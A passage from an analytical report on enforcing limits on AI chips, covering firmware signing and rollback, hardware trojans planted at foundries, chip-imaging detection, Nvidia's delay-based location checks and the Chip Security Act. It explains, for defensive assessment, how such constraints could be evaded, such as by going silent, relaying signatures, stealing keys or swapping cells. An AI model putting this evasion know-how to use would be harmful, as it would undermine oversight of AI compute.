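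Most of these are problems for cloud customers who want to keep their data private. An owner doesn't need to spy on its own computer, so the false "finished" signal is probably the most relevant to a hardware constraint. If a rule required a chip to wipe its memory between two jobs, for example to stop a developer carrying a half-trained model from one to the next, software that relied on that signal might record a wipe that hadn't happened. The researchers did not demonstrate such an attack, but they recommended protecting the signals.

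They also could not examine the largest part of the system, CUDA, the software through which nearly all AI programs use an Nvidia GPU. CUDA is closed-source, so the team had to guess how it protects data and commands. Nvidia's own accounts conflict in places. For example, a company talk and the company's patents assign attestation to different processors. The team tested one H100 at a time because its system didn't support the protected mode across several GPUs, the setup a large training run would use.

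Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU contains between 10 and 40 small control cores, and that the security logic on them appears to have passed formal verification. That is encouraging, but a proof covers only the properties chosen for it, and outsiders can't check which ones those were. The 2022 thieves claimed to have firmware source code and full documentation of Falcon, an older family of these control processors. If the claim was true, a criminal group may have learned more about parts of Nvidia's firmware than the independent researchers could four years later.

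### Updates as the repair and the risk

Nvidia, AMD, AMI and Supermicro each repaired a flaw with an update. Anyone who can issue updates can also remove a constraint from every chip at once. A designer could avoid this risk by making the code permanent in silicon, as Yubico did, but then a flaw like the one in AMD's microcode check could not be repaired.

A chip can block a return to older firmware with tiny fuses, which it can burn but never restore. Each burnt fuse raises the minimum version the chip will accept by one. A chip with 32 fuses and a quarterly security update would run out after eight years, longer than most AI chips stay at the frontier. If a new release made a cluster unstable after the fuse was burnt, the owner couldn't return to the previous version and would have to wait for a fix. Manufacturers therefore often delay burning the fuse until a release has proved reliable,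 and until then an owner can still reinstall the older version with the security flaw.

Rollback protection can also help someone who has stolen a signing key. They could release firmware with the highest possible version number, and a chip that installed it and burned all its fuses would then reject every genuine fix as out of date. To prevent this, the chip could refuse to raise the minimum version by more than one step at a time, or require a second signature, made with a different key, before burning a fuse.

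A manufacturer can keep a signing key in a hardware security module that never releases it, so a thief who copies the company's files doesn't get the key. But a thief with an employee's login could still use the module to sign files, and the module would not have prevented Nvidia's mistake with driver 470.05, which the company signed itself.

Requiring several signatures protects against both kinds of failure, if the signers test what they sign. Suppose seven parties each hold a key, and each has a 5% chance of having it stolen in a given year. With a single key, the yearly chance of a forged update is 1 in 20. If five of the seven must sign, it falls to about 1 in 166,000. That figure assumes the thefts are independent, which would be false if all seven parties bought the same security module or used the same software to prepare updates.

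Requiring several signatures can also delay a repair, so one compromise is to require fewer for some updates. Two or three might be enough for an emergency release that only adds restrictions, while relaxing a limit could require five. A chip can't tell from the code which kind of update it has received, so the rules would have to sit in a separate file, in a format simple enough for the chip to check that the new limit is no looser than the old one. Code that enforces the rules would still need the full set of signatures, since one altered line could switch off every limit.

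## Tampering in the supply chain: hidden circuits and intercepted shipments

A circuit inside the chip checks the signatures on a firmware update, no matter how many parties have to sign it. Someone who altered that circuit before the chip left the factory could make it accept any signature, and no firmware update could repair it. This takes far more planning than glitching a chip or modifying a file, but a single change can affect every chip in a production run.

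### Who could alter a chip, and when

Nvidia designs its AI chips but doesn't manufacture them. Its engineers describe the circuit in code and combine it with ready-made blocks, some from other firms. Software turns the description into a layout, a file of the shapes in each layer of the chip. A foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, uses the layout to produce masks, the stencils used to print each layer onto silicon. Nvidia's main foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. Other companies package the chip with its memory, mount it on a board and build the server.

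Yang, Hicks and colleagues point out in *A2* (2016) that different teams, often in different countries, handle these steps, and that a rogue engineer on any team could interfere.

| Stage | Who could interfere | What they could do | Chips affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit design | The designer's engineers, suppliers of ready-made blocks or design software | Write a backdoor into the circuit | Every chip of the model |
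| Layout | The designer or a contractor | Add or swap components | Every chip of the model |
| Hand-off to the foundry | Anyone who can get at the layout file | Swap components in the file | Every chip made from that file |
| Manufacture | Foundry staff | Alter masks or the chemical treatment of transistors | Every chip made that way |
| Packaging and assembly | Packaging firms, server makers, whoever fits a guarantee processor | Add, replace or leave out a part | The chips they handle |
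| Shipping and storage | Carriers, thieves, intelligence services | Open, alter or divert a shipment | One shipment at a time |

Tampering with the design or the masks suits a state because it is a class break, meaning that one change affects every chip made from them. A government may be able to order a foundry on its territory to cooperate, but it may not need to. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) observe in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that one person with access to the files could swap a few components, and the normal production process would carry the change into silicon.

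The method also has drawbacks for the attacker. The attacker has to make the change long before anyone can use it, and nobody can withdraw it once the chips are on sale. It also ends up in chips bought by the attacker's own companies and allies, and anyone else who discovers how to trigger it can use it.

To activate a hardware trojan, an attacker usually has to get a particular program onto someone else's machine, but a chip owner trying to escape a constraint can run any program it likes on its own chips.

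### A backdoor the size of one gate

The rare trigger that hides a trojan from factory tests needs extra circuitry, which an inspector might see. The A2 study showed how to make the trigger extremely small.

Yang and colleagues added a hidden circuit to the layout of the OR1200, an open-source processor, using only the gaps between existing circuits, as an attacker at a foundry would have to. They placed a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, next to a wire that ordinary programs seldom switch on and off. Each time the wire switches, the capacitor gains a little charge, which soon leaks away. If a program switches the wire many times in quick succession, the capacitor charges faster than it leaks. Once the charge passes a threshold, the circuit changes one bit in the processor, giving the program the privileges normally reserved for the operating system.

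The team had the chip manufactured and tested ten copies at six temperatures from −25 °C to 100 °C. The attack worked on all ten. In the faster of two versions, seven or eight switches in a row triggered the attack at the highest speed tested. Five ordinary test programs did not set it off. The attack needed as little as one extra gate and took up less than 0.08% of the chip. The same trigger in conventional digital logic would have required 91 components. The attack slowed the wire by about 1.2 picoseconds, which the team considered almost impossible to measure in practice.

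On a guarantee processor, the equivalent target might be the bit that records whether a licence is valid. Yang and colleagues also note that an attacker could tune the circuit to work only in the cold. Factory tests at room temperature would then miss it, but the owner of a data centre could activate it by turning up the cooling.

The researchers had designed the chip, so they already knew which wire and which bit to use. An attacker at a foundry would have to work this out from the layout, which the researchers think is feasible with standard design tools and easier with a public specification. Petrie and Aarne's plan to publish the guarantee processor's circuit would therefore help a foundry employee decide where to put a backdoor, even though it would also let outsiders look for one.

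An even less visible kind of trojan changes only the chemical treatment of existing transistors and adds no gates or wires. Yang and colleagues consider these trojans very hard to find by inspection but easier to catch by testing, because they leave little room for an elaborate trigger.

### Comparing chips with their design files

In 2023 Endres Puschner, Steffen Becker and colleagues tested whether inspectors could find small changes by photographing a chip and comparing it with its design. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, they already had both the design files and the finished chips because one team member had designed several chips for his doctorate. They couldn't alter the finished chips, so he altered the files in 40 places. The others searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

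The chips came from four generations of manufacturing, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, with smaller numbers meaning denser circuits. The team stripped the chips down, which destroys them, and took several thousand electron-microscope images of the lowest layers. An algorithm then compared each standard cell, a small ready-made component such as a logic gate, with the design file. It found 37 of the 40 changes, missing three at 28 nanometres, and raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells.

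Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images in 2026 with a different method, comparing the positions of vias, the vertical connections within each cell. Their results cover the 24 changes that replaced one standard cell with another, six at each size.

| Size | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
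| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The 2023 method raised fewer false alarms at 65 and 40 nanometres than at 90, but did much worse at 28. Each size was tested with one chip design and six swaps, so chance or the quality of particular images could have strongly affected the results. Ruhr University Bochum notes that a speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells on the smallest chip, and that a clean room and a specialised microscope should help.

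Dorschel and colleagues found that better images would solve only part of the problem. They averaged images of up to 50 copies of each type of cell, which removed most of the dirt and noise, and then scored the similarity between types from 0 to 1. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 at 90, 65 and 40 nanometres, and 0.5 at 28 nanometres. At 28 nanometres, five pairs of cells had different functions but identical via patterns, compared with one pair at 90 nanometres, one at 40 and none at 65.

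In most lookalike pairs, one cell outputs a 1 where the other outputs a 0. The new method found all 24 planted swaps, but it cannot detect a swap between cells with identical patterns. To show what an attacker could do with such swaps, the researchers altered the layout of Ibex, an open-source processor core. Two swaps at 28 nanometres, or three at 65, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. They tested the altered designs only in simulation. Ibex is also the core of OpenTitan, an open security chip that Petrie and Aarne mention as a possible starting point for the guarantee processor.

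These swaps had no trigger, so any test that tried a forbidden operation would have exposed them. If designers avoid the nine lookalike cell types at 28 nanometres, an attacker who substitutes one of them leaves a visible difference. Avoiding them increased the area of the test design by only 0.013%.

### Inspecting an AI chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* gives the manufacturing size of AI chips as below 7 nanometres, but no published experiment of this kind has tested chips below 28 nanometres. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to look more alike as sizes shrink further, though they base this on one set of cells at 28 nanometres. The 2023 success rate may therefore not apply to an H100.

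The number of cells is also a problem. The 2023 method raised one false alarm for every 3,000 cells. At that rate, Petrie's 10,000 security blocks, with about 9,000 gates each, would produce 30,000 false alarms per chip, which would take a reviewer 500 hours at one minute each. An inspector could reduce the false alarms by comparing images of several chips, because dust falls in different places on each chip while a change to the masks appears on all of them.

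If the attacker altered the masks for the whole run, a handful of chips is also a large enough sample. As with the seals, the result then depends on whether the inspector's equipment can detect the change. An attacker who used altered masks for only a few batches would be harder to catch, because the inspector would need samples from every batch.

Manufacturing the guarantee processor as a separate chip at 40 or 65 nanometres would make it easier to inspect, and more foundries could produce it. But the same design would be larger and slower, and it would lose the protection of sitting on the same silicon as the accelerator.

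### Evidence from real events

The best-documented case of a state tampering with equipment in transit is that of the US National Security Agency (NSA). In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA newsletter from 2010, leaked by Edward Snowden. It describes how the agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to its targets, took them to a secret site, installed implants that would report back, then repackaged the equipment and sent it on. In one example, an implant made contact months later from equipment meant for Syria's state telecommunications company. A photograph shows staff opening a box marked with the logo of Cisco, an American network-equipment maker. Cisco later said it was sending some equipment to unrelated addresses to make interception harder.

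This evidence is strong because it comes from the agency's own records, but it concerns a method that works on one shipment at a time. Interception suits spying on a chosen data centre better than unlocking 100,000 chips, and an owner trying to escape a constraint does not need to intercept its own order. The main danger is to the buyer, since a rival state could replace a guarantee processor with one that leaks data or shuts the chip down. Here the tamper-responsive enclosure helps the buyer, provided the manufacturer seals it before shipping and the buyer checks the chip's attestation on arrival.

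Evidence of implants added during manufacture is much weaker. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek, citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese operatives had arranged for subcontractors to add tiny chips to Supermicro's server boards, which had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. According to the report, the chips connected to the baseboard management controller, which would have given them wide access to the server. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the report, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. An outside firm hired by Supermicro tested a sample of boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a follow-up in 2021.

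The method is technically plausible, but nobody appears to have publicly shown an altered board in the eight years since. That counts heavily against the report, because if the boards had reached so many companies, many engineers could have photographed one.

There also seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a foundry planting a trojan in a commercial chip. Communications of the ACM described the danger as theoretical until A2, a laboratory chip that its attackers designed themselves. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because hardly anyone takes chips apart to look for trojans.

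### Chips that never get the safety part

With the retrofitted version of flexHEG, a thief can avoid the constraint without a trojan by diverting accelerators before they are fitted with a guarantee processor. If a third party is due to fit a million accelerators and 1% disappear on the way, the thief has 10,000 unconstrained chips, the scale of unauthorised use that Petrie's off-switch design aims to prevent. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the retrofitted version may need extra supply-chain security. Smuggled finished chips, by contrast, still carry whatever constraint the manufacturer built in.

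Each H100 already has its own identity key, so a regulator could list every chip at the factory and check for missing ones once the guarantee processors were in place. Investigators could then look for the missing chips, though those chips would still work. A packaging plant could also keep working chips off the factory list by recording them as rejects.

The manufacturer could make stolen chips less useful by designing the accelerator not to start without its guarantee processor. That check would probably run in the accelerator's firmware, so a thief could try to bypass it with a voltage glitch or a firmware flaw.

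### Which defences need an honest foundry

Some defences protect only the steps before manufacture, or rely on parts that the same foundry makes.

| Defence | What it can catch | Does it assume an honest foundry? |
|---|---|---|
| Published design | Backdoors in the circuit design | Yes, unless someone compares finished chips with it |
| Signed layout files and strict access rules | Changes on the way to the foundry | Yes |
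| Electrical tests against a reference chip | Larger added circuits | Yes, at least for the reference chip |
| Sensors on the chip | Unusual behaviour | Yes, because the foundry makes the sensors |
| Imaging randomly chosen chips | Visible added or swapped components | No |
| Reprogrammable logic | Trojans aimed at one particular circuit | Partly |
| Parts from several makers | A trojan in one maker's part | No, if most of the makers are honest |

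Sensors for detecting trojans have improved since A2. *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) notes that many earlier methods assumed a trojan consists of digital logic, an assumption A2 disproved. But a foundry that can add a trojan can also alter the circuit meant to detect it.

Open designs and imaging work best together. Imaging alone shows only whether the foundry followed the design, so it would miss a backdoor already in the design file. Publishing a guarantee processor's code also doesn't help if the rest of the accelerator is secret and contains a way to bypass that processor.

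Imaging has limits even when the inspector chooses the chips. The methods that leave a chip intact either need a particle accelerator or show too little detail. Changes to the chemical treatment of transistors may not appear in ordinary electron-microscope images. More sensitive imaging can reveal some of them, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be costly and difficult across a whole chip. It might be affordable for a small guarantee processor. They conclude that no practical defence exists against a foundry free to change anything. Their tests cover only an attacker who swaps standard cells.

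**Reprogrammable logic** can make tampering at the foundry harder. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuit the user sets after manufacture by loading a configuration. Nobody at the foundry knows which part will later check licences, so an attacker there can't easily choose a target, as was done in the A2 attack. Petrie and Aarne add that an FPGA's uniform structure may be easier to inspect, and that the user can switch between configurations that do the same job using different parts of the chip.

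The configuration then needs the same protection as firmware, because an owner who replaced it would in effect replace the guarantee processor. The part of the FPGA that loads the configuration and checks its signature is fixed in hardware, so a foundry could still insert a trojan there. FPGAs are also slower and larger than dedicated circuits, which matters if the guarantee processor has to recompute samples of an accelerator's work.

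Using several makers can limit the damage from a trojan that inspectors cannot detect. If each maker in Petrie and Aarne's three-way majority vote has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others, the chance that a majority is compromised is about 0.7%. A stricter rule could let the chip run only when all three agree. An attacker would then have to compromise all three to bypass the constraint, and the chance of that is 1 in 8,000. But any one compromised maker could stop the chip, and the chance that at least one is compromised is about 14%.

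These figures assume that the makers don't share a weakness. Three foundries making the same published circuit would all reproduce any mistake in it. Some component also has to compare the three processors' answers, and an attacker who controls it can ignore those answers. This component could be simple enough to make at an older process size and inspect completely, but the accelerator still has to act on its output.

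Splitting the embedded off-switch among several manufacturers is harder, because the foundry that makes the accelerator also makes its security blocks. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests placing some blocks in the logic layer of the memory stacks, where they would be harder to reach with an ion beam. If a different company made that layer, an attacker would have to compromise both manufacturers to remove the constraint, though either one could still shut the chip down.

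## A constraint in use: Nvidia's location checks and the Chip Security Act

A factory register can show that a chip is missing, but not where it went. Nvidia now has a tool that estimates a chip's location remotely, and the US Congress may soon require location checks on exported AI chips. Both are responses to smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia disputes the scale, and said in October 2026 that the diversion uncovered so far was insignificant, according to the news site Infobae.

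### How a delay limits a distance

In a delay-based location check, a trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number to sign, as in attestation, and also measures how long the reply takes.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. The delay covers a round trip, so each millisecond allows at most 100 km between the server and the chip. Suppose an exporter has permission to sell a chip to a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the trusted server is across the strait in Singapore. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre.

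An owner can slow a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so a chip in Shenzhen can be made to look farther from Singapore but not nearer. Relaying messages through a computer in Johor doesn't help, because that computer can't sign the reply and has to wait for the chip. Congested networks and indirect cables can also make a chip look farther away than it is, so the server should repeat the test and use the fastest reply.

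The calculation depends on assumptions about signal speed and signing time. Radio and laser links through air or space carry signals at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would assume that a chip replying in 4 milliseconds could be up to 600 km from the server. A signature that takes 5 milliseconds to compute adds 500 km of uncertainty, unless the server subtracts the signing time and trusts that no owner can make the chip sign faster. A designer could avoid this by having the chip and the server agree on a secret beforehand, so that the timed reply needs only a very quick calculation.

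Location checks are harder near borders. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so a server in Hanoi would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out a chip on the Chinese side.

GPS would be more precise in principle, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. The article also reports that researchers have demonstrated the delay method on H100s.

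*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even $12.5 million is small compared with the $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips that, according to a Financial Times investigation, secretly reached China in three months.

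### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its tool in December 2025 as an optional service to help customers look after their GPUs. According to Nvidia's technical description of Fleet Intelligence, the customer installs a small program called an agent on each GPU server. The agent sends readings such as power use, temperature and errors to a service that Nvidia runs. The agent can't change any settings, and Nvidia publishes its source code. On recent chips, the service also runs an attestation check daily or on request.

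The location feature uses the method described above. According to TRT World, an Nvidia official said the feature would estimate a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's servers.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that these companies will use it to show the US Commerce Department which chips they have and where. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

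The estimated number of smuggled chips is roughly four times the number of GPUs that Nvidia monitors. The monitored GPUs are also a poor sample for judging whether the tool catches smugglers, because their owners installed it while it was optional.

TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the company gave no start date and did not explain how it would verify locations during audits. Nvidia's strongest means of enforcement is probably its control over future sales. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia, said his firm would adopt the tool if it helped customers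 get approval to buy GPUs.

### Four ways round the check

The easiest way to avoid a location check is not to answer it. A smuggler can leave the agent uninstalled or cut the server off from the internet, and the chip will work as before. The regulator can't assume that every unresponsive chip was smuggled, because legally held chips also stop responding when they break, sit in storage or lose their network connection. Suppose 2% of 100,000 legally held chips are offline on a typical day. Another 500 smuggled chips would be hard to pick out among those 2,000. If the regulator waits three months and only 100 of the legally held chips are still offline, the smuggled ones will stand out, but the smuggler will have had three months' use of them.

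The buyer may also no longer exist. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that smugglers often import chips legally through a shell company in a third country, which disappears after shipping them on to China. A manufacturer could reduce its losses by splitting large orders into batches and sending each one only after the chips in the previous batch had passed a location check.

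**Altered software.** The agent runs on a computer the owner controls, so the owner can change what it reports. A signature from the GPU would be much harder to fake, but Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It can monitor the H100, which is from the earlier Hopper generation, but not attest it. This gap is serious because vendors have openly sold H100s at a market in Shenzhen, according to a New York Times report cited by Transformer. The demonstrations on H100s suggest that Nvidia could close the gap.

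Even on newer chips, the server has to time the GPU's signed reply, not just the agent's reply. Otherwise an owner could run the agent in Johor, where it would answer quickly, and have it fetch the signature more slowly from a GPU in Shenzhen. Nvidia's technical description explains how the GPU proves its identity but not how the tool links that proof to the timing.

A location check also fails if the owner extracts the chip's signing key and lets a computer in the permitted country answer for it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank that supports mandatory checks, concedes in its paper *The Chip Security Act* that software or firmware methods are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that they would still deter smugglers from supplying large data centres, because the smugglers would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. That is a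 good argument if every chip has its own key, but it would fail if someone stole the keys in bulk from the manufacturer.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by physical characteristics of its hardware, so that a stolen key alone would not be enough to impersonate it. Their method recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. A regulator would have to tell hundreds of thousands of chips apart and know that an owner couldn't imitate a fingerprint in software.

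A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia without moving a chip. Every location report would be accurate, but the company could still use the chips. The Commerce Department tried to close this gap in November 2026 with rules on remote access, which require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Legislation, licensing and knowing who the customers are can deal with this problem, but a better location check can't.

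### What CSET found

In CSET's September 2026 report, *Tracking AI Chips*, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five kinds of check: visits by inspectors, inspection of chips sent in by post, inspection by video, inventory software, and methods that estimate a chip's position remotely. They assessed whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In the interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise said that only inspectors' visits and "ping-based" checks, their name for the delay method, met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also not accurate enough or could not be verified.

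The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than the delay method. That result depends on how often smugglers would defeat the remote check, and nobody has data on that because no government has yet required one. Feldgoise also said the delay method had serious limitations and recommended visits as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

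He expected location checks to give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evading them, but not to stop smuggling. He said nobody could know how much smuggling the checks would deter.

Fleet Intelligence is inventory software with an added delay check, so it combines two of CSET's categories. Whether it meets CSET's security criterion therefore depends on how Nvidia links the delay measurement to the chip's signature.

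### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group that included Representative Bill Foster introduced a matching bill in the House. By early December 2026 it was close to becoming law. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed, agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

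The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the department up to a year, up from 180 days in the 2025 bill, and limits it to techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law. This limit probably rules out requiring anything like an integrated guarantee processor. The Standard reports that chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

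Under the Act, the Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits of the buyer's site. The department might not require delay-based checks. Eastland describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the department could accept a kind of tool that CSET considered insecure.

Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, and that an owner warned in advance could rearrange the evidence. An owner could fill empty racks with borrowed GPUs, for instance. An inspector could detect this by having each GPU sign a random number during the inspection and comparing the GPU's identity with the export record.

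The Act also would not require a way to switch off a chip. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that the Act may not be construed as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The group claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms, but the clause only says that the Act does not require them. It would not stop a manufacturer from adding a kill switch, or a later Congress from requiring one.

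### Is the technology ready?

Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that the technology to track chips was readily available and that Nvidia had already built much of it into its products. Independent experts interviewed for the article, *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, agreed. James Petrie, who worked on both proposed designs, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows its processors already contain the necessary key.

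The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, took the opposite view. In July 2025 it joined other trade bodies in asking Congress to fully review technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 it opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) recounts that Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him something different in private. He said their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so this is only one side's account. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would itself require a tracking tool.

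That announcement makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible, at least in a basic form. A better objection is that there seems to be no published test in which skilled attackers tried to fake the location of a large number of GPUs. The demonstrations on H100s showed only that a chip can respond and a server can time the response.

### Does a built-in control create a weakness?

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that the regulator claimed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. Its argument that a kill switch would itself be a weakness dates from this dispute.

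Supporters of the Act reply that a location check doesn't need a kill switch. Someone who broke into the server that times the replies could falsify results or send extra challenges, but couldn't use it to shut down a chip that has no kill switch. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* makes the same point about Fleet Intelligence, which could show Nvidia that a GPU was in China but couldn't switch it off.

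This addresses the objection to kill switches but leaves other risks. Fleet Intelligence puts Nvidia's software on every enrolled server and collects far more data than a location check needs. A hacker who broke into Nvidia's service might learn where its customers' chips are and how heavily they use them. A hacker who slipped malicious code into a software update might get into the servers. Publishing the code helps customers guard against malicious updates if someone examines each release before installing it. A check that sent only a random number and a signature would expose much less data.

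The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that mandatory tracking could lead to mandatory kill switches, and cites proposals by RAND and CNAS for chips that need renewable licences. The worry has some basis. Infobae reports that Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced processors to verify a licence before connecting. In 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up.

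Such a licence would close the gap that silence leaves, but it would also be open to Nvidia's objection to kill switches.

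## What the cases share, and how strong a constraint needs to be

A licence check like the one Foster proposes is useful only if it is hard enough to defeat. Published attacks on comparable hardware give some idea of how hard such a check would be to defeat. The costs in the table cover equipment but not labour, and a dash marks an unknown.

| Case | Access needed | Equipment cost | What the attacker gained | One device or a whole class | Repair | How long it had held |
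|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas DS5002FP chip, 1996 | Hands-on | About $300 | The chip's stored secrets | Each chip, by one method | — | — |
| IBM 4758, 2001 | Insider at the card for 10 to 20 minutes | $995 | Every exportable key | Each card, by one method | Update | Enclosure has no known public break |
| Plundervolt, 2019 | Administrator | None | Keys from protected programs | Class | Update | — |
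| Nvidia's mining limiter, 2021–22 | Owner running a program | None | Full mining speed on most cards | Class | Only if owners accepted new drivers | 6 months (partly), 14 months (fully) |
| AMD Secure Processor, 2021 | Hands-on, with soldering | $42 | Attestation keys, altered firmware | Each chip, but one key could vouch for other machines | Not in chips already sold | Up to 4 years |
| EUCLEAK, 2024 | Hands-on for minutes | €10,000 | A signing key | Each key | In some products | 14 years |
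| RP2350, 2024 | Hands-on | — | Stored secret or unsigned code | Each chip | Revised chip, for most attacks | Under 5 months |
| AMD microcode check, 2025 | Administrator | None | Power to load its own microcode | Class | Update | About 7 years |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Hands-on, plus the operating system | Under $1,000 | Forged attestation | Each machine, or a class if verifiers ignore identities | Not in existing processors | — |
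| Supermicro controllers, 2025 | Administrator | None | Altered firmware | Class | Update, after a failed first attempt | 8 months from the first repair |
| GPUThor, 2026 | Ordinary program | None | Control of the host computer | Similar cards, after 4 days' preparation | Only partial without new hardware | About a year from Nvidia's advice to use ECC |
| Xbox One, 2026 | Hands-on | — | Control of start-up | Each console | Not in original consoles | 12 years |

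The Dallas chip kept its programs in ordinary memory, encrypted with a key unique to each chip. A European signals agency had called chips of this series the most secure processors on general sale. Markus Kuhn fed one of them guessed instructions and watched its reactions until he could make it print out its own memory. The attack took him less than three months in a student laboratory, and he and Ross Anderson described it in 1996 in a paper also called *Tamper Resistance*.

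The attackers skipped a check, read a leaked secret or found that the designers had misused sound mathematics. Kuhn did not have to break the encryption on the chip he attacked, and none of the others defeated a modern cipher or signature method. Bond and Clayton came closest when they guessed a key on the IBM 4758, but they could do so only because IBM's software allowed a key short enough to guess.

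The equipment was cheap in almost every case, but finding the attack took a lot of work. Roche spent about two years on EUCLEAK, and Muench spent months on a glitch that looked simple afterwards. A constraint that seems breakable with $42 of electronics may therefore have taken its first attacker far more effort than that price suggests.

Software attacks spread most easily, but manufacturers could usually repair the flaws with an update. Hands-on attacks were slower to repeat, but several exploited flaws in silicon that nobody could change. GPUThor is an exception because it needs only software but a full repair needs new hardware, which is the worst combination for a constraint on AI chips.

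The last column is a poor measure of strength. EUCLEAK's flaw went undiscovered for 14 years because nobody had looked in the right place, while the RP2350 was broken after a few months with a cash prize on offer. The IBM enclosure's record is better evidence, since Anderson's group spent five years trying to break it. The table also lists only successful attacks, which researchers are more likely to publish than failures, so it can't show how often security hardware resists attack.

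### Hardware in an opponent's hands

Anderson and Kuhn thought it "imprudent" to assume that a chip can keep its secrets from a capable, motivated opponent. The critical question for them was whether the opponent could get unsupervised access to the device. An AI chip's owner has that access, usually to thousands of copies.

They looked for the strongest protection in use and found it around American nuclear weapons. According to their open sources, the designers assume that a hostile government would sacrifice several stolen bombs to get one that works. The weapons therefore destroy their arming codes, and may wreck themselves, when someone tampers with them. Engineers once learned that 1-millimetre fragments of a chip had survived a protective explosion, so they split its keys into two parts and stored them more than a millimetre apart. Even with these measures, the armed forces guard the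 weapons and hold surprise inspections.

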